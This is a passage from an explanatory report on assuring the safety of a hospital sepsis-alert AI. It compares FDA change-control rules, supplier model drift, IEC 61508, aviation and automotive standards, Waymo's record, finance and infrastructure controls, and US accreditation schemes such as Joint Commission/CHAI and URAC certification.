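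Retraining needs particular care when doctors have been acting on the program's alerts. Patients who looked dangerously ill often recovered because they were treated, and a model retrained on their records may learn that those danger signs are harmless. In a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate doctors saving patients with the help of a model that predicts death. They then retrained the model on the resulting data. With sensitivity held at 90%, its specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one round of retraining. Real doctors would not respond as predictably as the simulation assumed, but a sepsis vendor should at least record which patients had an alert and what treatment followed.

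Some companies would like models that learn continuously from each new patient. *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), by King & Spalding, a law firm that advises manufacturers, describes testing the whole device after every change as a significant barrier to this. That is true, but the barrier seems justified for a sepsis alert, because a hospital with 40 cases a month couldn't tell whether yesterday's version was better than today's.

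Hospitals also need to check updates themselves, because an FDA-approved plan doesn't guarantee that an update suits local patients, and software that isn't a medical device may have no plan at all. Joyce and colleagues want vendors to point out any change that could affect safety, and hospitals to review the tool again where necessary. A hospital could keep a fixed set of old records, run each new version on them before installing it, and review every patient whose alert appears or disappears. This takes an afternoon, because only those patients need review.

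### When the supplier changes the language model

A vendor that adds written advice to its sepsis alert will probably use another company's language model. If that company changes the model, the advice may change even though the vendor hasn't changed its own code. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's quality rules require new testing after release when a design changes, but a generative model may change continuously or drift without a distinct change to trigger that testing.

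The FDA has not decided how to handle this. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency's August 2026 discussion paper considers options from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, including change control plans. The sepsis vendor would still have to evaluate the finished product, a heavy responsibility for a company with what the FDA calls "limited visibility" into the underlying model (as summarised by Eglovitch).

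Covington notes that the FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help. A contract might require 90 days' notice of any change and access to the old and new models side by side. The vendor can also fix its product to one version, but if the supplier later withdraws that version, this only delays the change. The FDA has also raised the idea of a voluntary file in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. This would help the FDA more than the sepsis vendor, which might never see the contents.

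The vendor therefore needs a test that can detect an unannounced change. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in 2% of replies, and a change by the supplier doubles this to 4%. With 100 test cases, the vendor expects two errors before the change and four after, and an alarm set three standard deviations above the expected count would catch the change only about one time in ten. With 1,000 cases, it expects 20 errors before and 40 after, and the alarm would catch the change about 85% of the time. Running 1,000 cases overnight is cheap, although someone has to grade the replies. If a language model grades them, its version has to stay fixed, or the vendor won't know which model has changed.

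### The guidance on the whole life cycle

The FDA published a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI devices, and what a company should submit to the agency before selling one. As of December 2026 it is still a draft.

The FDA put the guidance on the lower-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, then moved it to its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Being a priority doesn't give the guidance a deadline, so for now a hospital that wants a vendor to monitor its sepsis alert and report the results every month should require this in the contract.

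## How aviation, road vehicles, finance and infrastructure set the same goals

A hospital that sets its own limits for a sepsis alert has little to compare them with. Engineers in other industries have set limits, often numerical, on dangerous failures for decades, and have had to decide what to do when a machine-learning model can't meet them.

### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It gives each safety function, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 based on how much the function has to reduce the risk.

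Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerously high once every five years, and the tank then bursts unless the valve closes. If a burst could kill several people, the company might accept one burst in 10,000 years, so the valve may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, which requires level 3. If a burst could only bruise one worker, the company might accept one in 100 years, so the valve may fail on up to one demand in 20, which requires level 1.

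| Level | Needed at most once a year: failures allowed | Needed more often: dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 demands | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 demands | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

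The sepsis alert belongs in the right-hand column, since 240 patients a year need it. It misses 48 of them, or one every 183 hours, which is about 550 times the rate that even level 1 allows. The alert still has some value, because nurses would be looking for sepsis without it, but a hospital shouldn't plan its staffing as if the alert were as reliable as a safety valve.

The figures work best for parts that wear out. IEC (2022) separates random hardware failures, such as these parts breaking, from systematic failures, which include software errors, badly planned maintenance and a specification that omits a necessary function. Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, and integrity levels were introduced because systematic failures became more important as systems grew more complex. A valve maker can estimate how often a spring breaks, but software does not wear out. For software,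 the standard therefore prescribes working methods, which get stricter as the level rises. For example, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and review that code.

Learned software is hard to check against requirements in this way. If a programmer writes a rule that raises an alert when lactate exceeds 4, a reviewer can find the line and compare it with the requirement. In a trained model, the same behaviour may depend on thousands of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to the requirement on its own. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly to advise against using it to correct faults at level 2 and above.

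ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI techniques into those that existing standards can cover, those that could be covered with additional methods, and those for which no known methods would be enough. Guarding AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function is the easiest of the three uses to justify today, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. A shutoff valve, for example, still closes at its set pressure whatever the AI does. Runtime assurance in aircraft works the same way.

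The earlier document is a technical report, so it can describe methods but can't require them. The first part of its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is titled "Requirements". According to BSI, the series keeps the same scope and includes general advice on how security threats can affect safety. The series was still in draft in April 2026, when comments closed on the third part, a set of worked examples (ISO/IEC).

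### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets numerical limits on how often a failure may happen, with stricter limits for more severe failures.

| Severity | Example of the effect | Probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 or less |
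| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion or less |

The last figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the new aircraft to do better than one such accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total against every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally:

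1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The number is based on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption, but it has lasted because aircraft built to it have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA doesn't treat it as a goal for the accident rate. A manufacturer whose calculations meet the number still doesn't comply if experience suggests the failure can happen.

Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two computers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Proving the rate by flying would take too long. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years to reach that total.

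The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, and it counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same neural network would not meet that standard, because they would make the same errors on the same images. Two different networks trained on the same images may not be much more independent. A hospital that buys a second sepsis model to check the first should find out whether their errors are independent, especially if both were trained on diagnoses by the same doctors.

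The number doesn't cover mistakes in the software either. As in IEC 61508, the manufacturer has to follow a stricter development process when an error would have worse consequences. Level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level C is for software whose failure would be no worse than major.

### What aviation lets a learned model do

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by how much it does without people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

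- Level 0 gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person, who decides.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions itself while a person oversees it.
- Level 3 works with little or no human intervention at the time.

A sepsis score on a nurse's screen would be Level 1. A program that orders antibiotics would be Level 2 if a doctor watched and could stop each order, and Level 3 without that supervision.

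EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that the agency had not answered them by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. Only a concept paper from June 2026 covers Level 3, and it also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. One system shown at EASA's September conference helps a crew compare options in an emergency, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

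The agency advises other regulators that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, advice that hospitals could also use. It wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also proposes that a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. Without such a check, the tool needs more evidence as the risk rises. The nurse's examination checks the sepsis alerts that appear, but there is no check for cases where the tool fails to raise an alert.

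A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working since 2019 on a narrower standard for engineers who develop machine learning for aircraft and air traffic control. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It excludes models that would need an assurance level above C, so a learned model could not be the only thing preventing a hazardous or catastrophic failure. The first edition also leaves out security and human factors.

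The first American ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

A fault that silences the sepsis alert could be rated hazardous on aviation's scale, since it could kill a patient, and the draft standard would rule the model out unless something else caught the fault. That would be too strict for an alert that adds to the nurses' rounds but about right for one that replaces them. Aviation engineers ask what else would prevent harm if the model failed, which is a better question for a hospital than whether the model is accurate.

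European law leaves these details to the aviation agency, because the AI Act applies to aircraft through aviation's own rules. The EU made a similar arrangement for industrial machinery in May 2026, but the rules meant to take over were not ready. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write them, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The paper, written for trade unions, argues for stronger protection and gives a fair example, in which an AI brake on a forklift truck fails to recognise a worker and no record exists to show whether the sensor or the training data was at fault.

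### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive itself, such as road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be mapped streets in Phoenix at up to 45 miles an hour, day or night, but not in snow.

Testers use the domain to choose what to test, and passengers and regulators use it to learn what the company is claiming. The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain and do something safe, such as pulling over. This last task is the difficult one because, although snow is easy to define in a document, the car has to decide from its sensors when a wet road has become a snowy one.

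Aviation has adopted the idea and has a similar problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about a particular model. For example, if the operating conditions include heavy rain, someone still has to decide how many rainy images the training data needs.

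Carmakers have two older safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that stops working, and sets numerical limits on random hardware failures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera records a person in a wheelchair but the software doesn't recognise them as a pedestrian. Most of the sepsis program's missed cases are of this second kind, because the program runs as designed and still gives the patient a low score.

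ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, specify the data, look for the causes of errors, test the model, and assemble the results into a safety case. They then watch for new problems on the road. The specification sets no acceptable error rate for a model. Like ISO 14971 in medicine, it standardises the process by which a company decides what is acceptable.

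### Waymo's record in 2026

By November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week in several American cities. *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The article also reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

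The first figure is strong evidence about injuries. For every 1,000 injury crashes human drivers would have had over those miles, Waymo's cars had about 180, a difference too large to be due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, since a driver on a quiet suburban road has fewer crashes than one in central San Francisco. But companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, so outsiders can at least check Waymo's crash count.

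The mileage provides much less evidence about deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, the 3/n rule would allow a true rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human average. The miles were also largely driven in cities, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so they are weak evidence about freeways.

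Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted when its cars drove into the closed construction lane, so the incident wouldn't have changed the 82% figure. But the cars failed to recognise that conditions had changed and to stop, and on another night there might have been workers in the lane. Several cars made the same mistake because they run the same software, whereas when a human driver misreads a barrier, other drivers usually don't.

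California took freeways out of the domain but left Waymo's cars on city streets, where the evidence for them is good. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Similarly, if the sepsis alert failed on patients who had just had surgery, a hospital could switch it off on the surgical ward and keep it elsewhere, provided the hospital had recorded results for each ward.

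### Banks, trading firms and power plants

On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury published a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a shared vocabulary to go with it. Government and industry groups developed the framework together by adapting NIST's general framework to finance, according to the department's announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

The Cyber Risk Institute's framework starts with a questionnaire that places a bank in one of four stages. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists them as initial, with little AI in use; minimal, with low-risk uses; evolving, with high-risk uses in production; and embedded, with AI throughout the organisation. The stage determines which of 230 controls apply, which spares a small bank excessive paperwork. But the stage describes the whole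 institution, while IEC 61508 and the aviation rules grade each function by the harm it could do. A small hospital with very little AI might still have one program that orders antibiotics, and that program would need the strictest controls.

The framework isn't mandatory (Braswell, 2026, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*), but the law firm ZwillGen expects it to come up in examinations, audits and contracts (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body that promotes the framework, has asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, to refer to it. In its letter to the Board, the institute recommends checks on inputs and outputs, staged deployment and strict limits on what a system may do.

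Finance already has a binding rule of that last kind. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have automatic controls that block orders above set limits. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the next year for inadequate controls. Knight lacked a control on the total, which it needed because each order could look ordinary by itself. The sepsis program likewise needs a cap on orders per hour, because a cap on each dose wouldn't stop it from ordering antibiotics for every patient on a ward after a data fault.

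For power, water and other infrastructure, the closest counterpart is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in December 2025 with Australia's cyber agency and partners in several other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Under its principles, operators should understand how AI can fail, decide whether a particular use justifies the risk, assign responsibility, test the system, and keep human oversight and a way to fall back to safe operation. The document states that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment. It also recommends designs that send data out to the AI without giving the AI a way back into the control network.

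The principles are voluntary and specify no failure rate. That matters less in a chemical plant than it would in a hospital, because the plant already has shut-off valves that have an integrity level and operate even if the AI fails. A hospital has few equivalent safeguards and usually relies on a busy person as its last line of defence.

### What hospitals could borrow

The sectors differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. The entries below describe mainly American practice.

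| | Healthcare | Aviation | Road vehicles | Finance | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | The maker sets its own | 1 in 1 billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | For hardware faults, not for a model's errors | None for AI in the Treasury's framework | Integrity levels for safety functions, none for AI |
| Operating conditions | Statement of intended use | Limits approved with the aircraft | Operational design domain | Stated purpose of each model | Design limits of the plant |
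| Independent approval before use | The FDA, but only for medical devices | Regulator approves each design | State permits for driverless cars; no federal approval before sale | Usually none for a single model; examiners look later | Varies by industry |
| Accident investigation | Usually by the hospital itself | Independent national board | The same board, for selected crashes | By regulators | By regulators, for major blackouts |
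| Duty to report | Makers of devices; narrower for hospitals | Airlines must report accidents at once | Companies must report driverless crashes | Banks must report serious computer incidents within 36 hours | Utilities must report major disturbances |

Aviation's billion-hour figure wouldn't transfer, since no diagnostic program or doctor comes near it, but the method behind it would. The British officials began with the total harm they would accept and divided it among the causes. The safety case for the sepsis alert sets a limit of four seriously harmed patients a year and includes an estimate of three from missed cases. Of the remaining one, the hospital might allow 0.2 a year for alerts that get lost on the way to a nurse. If nurses' rounds catch half of those patients, as before, each lost alert causes 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.0625, expected injuries. The hospital can therefore tolerate 0.2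 ÷ 0.0625, or about three lost alerts a year out of 192, which is one in 60.

A tester can confirm that by sending 180 dummy alerts with no failures. A promise of at most one lost alert in 10,000 is more than 150 times stricter than this hospital needs, and checking it would take 30,000 dummy alerts. The hospital would do more good by spending its money on the missed cases.

An operational design domain would clearly improve on many statements of intended use. A statement such as "adults on general wards" specifies only the patients, whereas a domain would also require that laboratory data be less than an hour old, that a blood count be available and that lactate be reported in the agreed unit. Software can check these conditions continuously and alert the nurse when one isn't met. It can't easily check whether similar patients were rare in the model's training data.

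Healthcare can also adopt independent investigation. In 2017 England set up a body, modelled partly on its air-accident investigators, to investigate healthcare failures without assigning blame. In 2025 the government decided to move that work into the regulator that inspects hospitals, which may make staff less willing to speak frankly. The number of cases is another obstacle. Investigators can examine every airliner crash, but sepsis contributes to hundreds of thousands of American deaths a year, so healthcare investigators could examine only a sample or groups of similar cases.

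The reporting rule for driverless cars is probably the practice most worth copying, because a company has to report a crash if the automated system was driving at the time or shortly before, whether or not anyone blames the software. A hospital that checks the program's log after every death from sepsis could apply the same rule by sending the log, the version number and the time of treatment to a shared registry. Most of those reports would show nothing wrong with the program, but they would show how often patients die when the program has worked, which is missing from today's databases.

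## Who writes the frameworks and who checks compliance

American hospitals largely decide for themselves whether to test their sepsis alerts, count the cases the alerts miss or tell anyone when a patient dies. The FDA reviews some such software before sale, but it doesn't inspect the wards that use it. Private organisations write most of the advice on using it safely, and in 2026 they began certifying hospitals that follow that advice.

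### From a blueprint to a certificate

The main line of American guidance begins with the Coalition for Health AI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023). It followed a year of discussions with the Partnership on AI, so the Partnership contributed to the medical details but left others to write them.

The Blueprint takes most of its headings from NIST's AI framework but puts usefulness first, meaning that a program must benefit patients or their care as well as be accurate. For safety, the baseline is that patients should do no worse than before. An accurate program can fail this if nurses rely on it too much. For example, nurses might have recognised 88% of sepsis cases in time before a new alert was introduced. If the alert flags 80% of cases and nurses now spot only a quarter of the rest, the total falls to 85%.

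The Coalition left the choice of safety measures to a later guide, and it had no inspectors. In June 2025 it formed an alliance with the Joint Commission, which has inspectors and, by its own count, reaches more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission (2025)). The two published their first guidance that September, and the Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, described it as helping organisations "self-govern with AI" (Coalition for Health AI (2025)).

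The guidance, the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, has seven elements:

1. Governance: a named leader, written policies and regular reports to the hospital's board.
2. Privacy and transparency: telling patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care.
3. Data security: encryption, access controls and limits on what suppliers may do with patients' data.
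4. Monitoring: regular checks, more often for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions.
5. Incident reporting: voluntary, confidential reports to an independent body.
6. Risk and bias: asking suppliers about known limitations, and testing on local data.
7. Training: instruction for each role, covering what a tool can't do.

The second element also calls for patients' consent "where and when relevant", which is hard to apply. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that doctors don't usually ask for consent to each piece of technology, and that the difficult question is what counts as relevant. Getting signed consent first would be impractical for a sepsis alert that scores every patient every 15 minutes. A notice at admission would be more realistic, but hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether even that is necessary.

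In May 2026 the Coalition published eight playbooks, which turn the guidance into baseline controls with examples and tools. More than 150 people helped to write them, according to Coalition for Health AI (2026). The playbooks cover policy, organisational structure, resources, the life cycle of a tool, risk assessment, data, suppliers and training. Incident reporting is a separate element in the guidance but does not have its own playbook.

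The Joint Commission launched its certification the following week. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the program is voluntary and open to hospitals accredited by other bodies. That summer, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first to earn the certification.

### What a reviewer examines

The certification has five areas. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives examples of what reviewers may look for, such as written policies on permitted and prohibited uses. The 2025 guidance supplies much of the remaining detail. The last column of the table below applies each area to the sepsis alert.

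| Area | What a reviewer can ask to see | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Policies on permitted and prohibited uses; who approves tools; reports to the board | Who approved the alert, and who may switch it off |
| Data management | Access logs; security assessments; agreements with suppliers | Whether the vendor may train new models on the hospital's records |
| Risk and bias reduction | A plan to find and reduce risks; suppliers' answers about known limitations | Missed cases and false alarms by age, sex and ethnic group |
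| Monitoring, evaluation and validation | Test results; who is responsible; how errors reach managers and vendors | The monthly count of missed cases, and what the hospital did when it rose |
| Transparency, education and training | Training records; what patients learn about AI in their care | Whether night nurses know that a low score doesn't rule out sepsis |

The Joint Commission certifies the organisation, not its software. A hospital could hold the certificate while using a sepsis program that misses two-thirds of cases, because the guidance sets no minimum sensitivity. Good monitoring should reveal the problem, but the hospital would still decide what to do about it. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the reviewer also doesn't judge whether a use of AI is appropriate. If a hospital lets a program order antibiotics, the certificate shows that the hospital has a process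 for deciding on such uses, but a patient may still disagree with the decision.

A vendor could easily blur the distinction between certifying a hospital and certifying a product. "Used in Joint Commission-certified hospitals" would be true of any product that a certified hospital had bought, regardless of its quality.

A reviewer also can't look at everything. Suppose a hospital uses 50 AI tools and monitors five of them badly. A reviewer who picks five tools at random has a 58% chance of missing all the badly monitored ones. It would be better to start with the tools that could do the most harm. Joint Commission inspectors already use tracers, in which they follow one patient's care through the hospital. A tracer for the sepsis alert might start with a patient who died of sepsis and check when the program raised an alert, who received it and what happened next. This would reveal more about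 the alert than its policy document does.

### Other certificates, codes and guides

URAC, a non-profit accreditor, launched a rival scheme in 2025 for both developers and users of healthcare AI. The scheme evaluates risk management, business management and performance monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. URAC awarded the first three accreditations in August 2026, and the total has since reached eight, according to a later headline on its website.

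*URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the first three went to a specialty pharmacy, a company that manages the health of groups of patients, and RediMinds, a consultancy whose accredited tools help settle disputes through an independent process. None of the three is a hospital. URAC examines how an organisation manages AI in its daily work, so buyers of an accredited developer's product still have to ask how often it is wrong.

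On 1 December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced a third scheme, to accredit radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026). The college already runs a registry of how imaging tools perform. If it used those data in its reviews, it could check results as well as paperwork, which would be harder for a general accreditor.

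Other organisations offer advice but don't certify that anyone follows it. The National Academy of Medicine, which advises the United States on health, published a code of conduct for AI in May 2025. Its six commitments include ensuring equity, involving the people affected and monitoring performance. The code can help a hospital's board set its priorities, but it is too broad for a reviewer to fail anyone for breaking it.

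The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on security, addresses a narrower problem in its guide to supplier risks. A hospital may not know which of the products it buys contain AI, or which other companies' models those products depend on. The guide covers finding, vetting and overseeing these tools for as long as the hospital uses them. It would help a hospital deal with the sepsis vendor whose written advice comes from another company's language model.

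The World Health Organization writes mainly for governments, which can turn its advice into law. Its 2021 guidance set out six ethical principles, including human autonomy and accountability. In its 2024 guidance on large models that handle text, images and other data, it recommended that governments require independent audits after release for models used on a large scale, and that the results be made public. The American certificates do not require audit results to be published.

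### The laboratories that would have tested products

The Coalition's original plan did include product testing. Its 2023 Blueprint proposed "assurance labs" to which developers and hospitals could submit their tools. A lab would test a tool on data from several institutions and issue a standard report. The results would go into a public registry, modelled on the one for clinical trials, where a hospital could compare products and see whether a tool had worked on patients like its own.

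The plan offered small hospitals a way to avoid much of the work of evaluating AI tools. Suppose 1,000 hospitals buy the same sepsis alert and each needs 200 hours to evaluate it fully, for a total of 200,000 hours. If a laboratory spent 2,000 hours on one thorough evaluation and each hospital spent 40 hours on a local check, the total would be 42,000 hours. Hospitals would still need the local check, because the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed very differently at hospitals in the same network. Palmieri and colleagues compare this arrangement to the way hospitals rely on state licensing for doctors' basic competence instead of examining every doctor themselves.

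In a December 2023 *JAMA* paper, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of laboratories to evaluate health AI. Shah's co-authors included officials from the FDA and the health department's technology office, so the idea appeared to have the Biden administration's support.

Opponents objected to who would run the laboratories. The Coalition had required laboratories to be independent, so that they would set minimum standards without favoring particular products. But a laboratory needs many patient records and people who understand AI, and the large hospitals and technology companies that have both often build AI themselves. A start-up might have to submit its sepsis alert to a hospital that was developing a competing one. The Blueprint suggested techniques that would let a laboratory test a product without seeing its code, which would protect the start-up's secrets but not ensure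 a fair evaluation.

Republican members of Congress raised the conflict of interest in 2024, and the Trump administration has since opposed the plan. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the concern is that a private coalition dominated by industry could entrench the leading vendors and become a de facto regulator. The objection is serious because a small company that failed the test might lose most of its customers without the rights of appeal it would have against a government agency.

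In January 2026 Palmieri and colleagues still described the network as a proposal. The Coalition's main products since then have been playbooks for hospitals, and hospitals and vendors still do the testing. A public laboratory would have resolved the objection about ownership, but it would need money. Palmieri and colleagues think that the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all AI used in healthcare, and that companies would have to spend heavily to meet its evidence requirements. They add that the health system might still save money overall, because hospitals would no longer repeat each other's work.

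### Whether companies write rules that suit them

The Blueprint names 14 institutions whose leaders sat on the Coalition's steering committee. Four are companies (Google, Microsoft, Optum and SAS) and none is a patients' organisation. The Coalition says its membership is open to everyone and includes patient advocates. Engineers at these companies know things about their products that outsiders don't, so a framework written without them would probably contain requirements that nobody could meet.

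Open membership only partly helps patients' groups influence a framework, because they can rarely spare someone for a year of meetings. A better test of influence is who has to do the work. The 2025 guidance places nearly all the duties on hospitals, which should test, monitor, train and report. It mentions vendors mainly as companies that hospitals should ask for information. The Joint Commission has a good reason for this, since it has authority over hospitals but not over software companies. The arrangement still suits vendors, and hospitals will have to use their contracts to pass some of the duties back to them.

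The Coalition also has "Governance Platform Partners", which will match their products to the controls in its playbooks. The playbooks are public, so a hospital can use them without buying anything. But the Coalition has less reason to keep its controls simple when its partners sell help with them.

The Joint Commission also has a conflict of interest, because the hospitals it inspects pay it and can switch to another accreditor. It has an affiliate that sells hospitals advice, under rules meant to keep the two separate. Similar arrangements are common among accreditors. Hospitals do have some reason to want credible inspections, since they gain little from a certificate that everyone knows is worthless. The Joint Commission could best show its independence by publishing how many applicants fail.

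### Whether the right hospitals apply

Voluntary schemes tend to attract organisations that were already careful. Hackensack Meridian had been refining its AI governance for years, according to its head of medical informatics (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). It earned the Joint Commission’s certificate about two months after the scheme launched, which would have been difficult for a hospital starting from nothing.

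Preparing for a review can change even a willing applicant. Pennic reports that URAC's evaluation prompted RediMinds, a consultancy, to adopt formal rules on "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval, and to restrict what staff may type into public language models. This is only one case, but the effect is plausible because a deadline and an outside reviewer get people to finish policies they have been meaning to write.

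Voluntary guidance can also gain force later. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had "not (yet)" made its AI guidance part of ordinary accreditation, which most hospitals need in order to be paid by public insurance, but it could still do so. Courts may also treat guidance from respected organisations as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A doctor sued over a missed case of sepsis could argue that testing the alert was the hospital's responsibility, and the hospital would then struggle to explain why it had ignored its own accreditor's advice.

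That prospect is worst for hospitals with little money. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of these could do an independent bias audit. Surveys show that independent and rural hospitals test their predictive models less than others. Courts may make allowances for a hospital's resources, but hospitals can't know that in advance.

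The Joint Commission and the Coalition have tried to keep the burden down. A hospital doesn't need a separate AI team, may use its existing safety committees, and can arrange for a vendor to supply monitoring. In *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026) that the certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Chandra Beasley of the South Carolina Primary Health Care Association praised the playbooks in the Coalition's announcement for recognising the limited capacity of community health centres. The Coalition had reason to choose favourable comments for its announcement, but Beasley's association does support the kind of clinics that critics worry about.

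Because every hospital may adapt the controls to its own resources and tolerance for risk, two certificates can represent very different amounts of checking. A small hospital that asks its vendor for monthly figures and one that tests the alert on its own patients might both qualify. It would be fairer to patients if the Joint Commission stated on each certificate which tools the hospital had tested locally and which it had accepted without local testing. Shared testing would help small hospitals more than lighter requirements would, so the loss of the laboratories matters most for them.

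### Whether certified hospitals harm fewer patients

No published study shows that certified organisations have fewer AI-related harms, so a hospital can't cite its certificate as proof that its patients are safer. This lack of evidence doesn't count against the schemes yet, because the Joint Commission's is six months old and URAC's first awards are newer.

Critics also object that reviewers check documents more than outcomes. The published examples of what the Joint Commission examines are mostly policies, plans and training. The Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025), which covers an older certificate, describes a review that the organisation under review prepares for in advance and that ends with a report and an exit conference. Hospitals can prepare training records for such a review more easily than they can reduce deaths.

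Reviewers have a reasonable case for checking documents. Serious harms are rare, hard to attribute to software and slow to come to light, but a reviewer can spot a missing fallback plan on the day of the review, without waiting for patients to be hurt.

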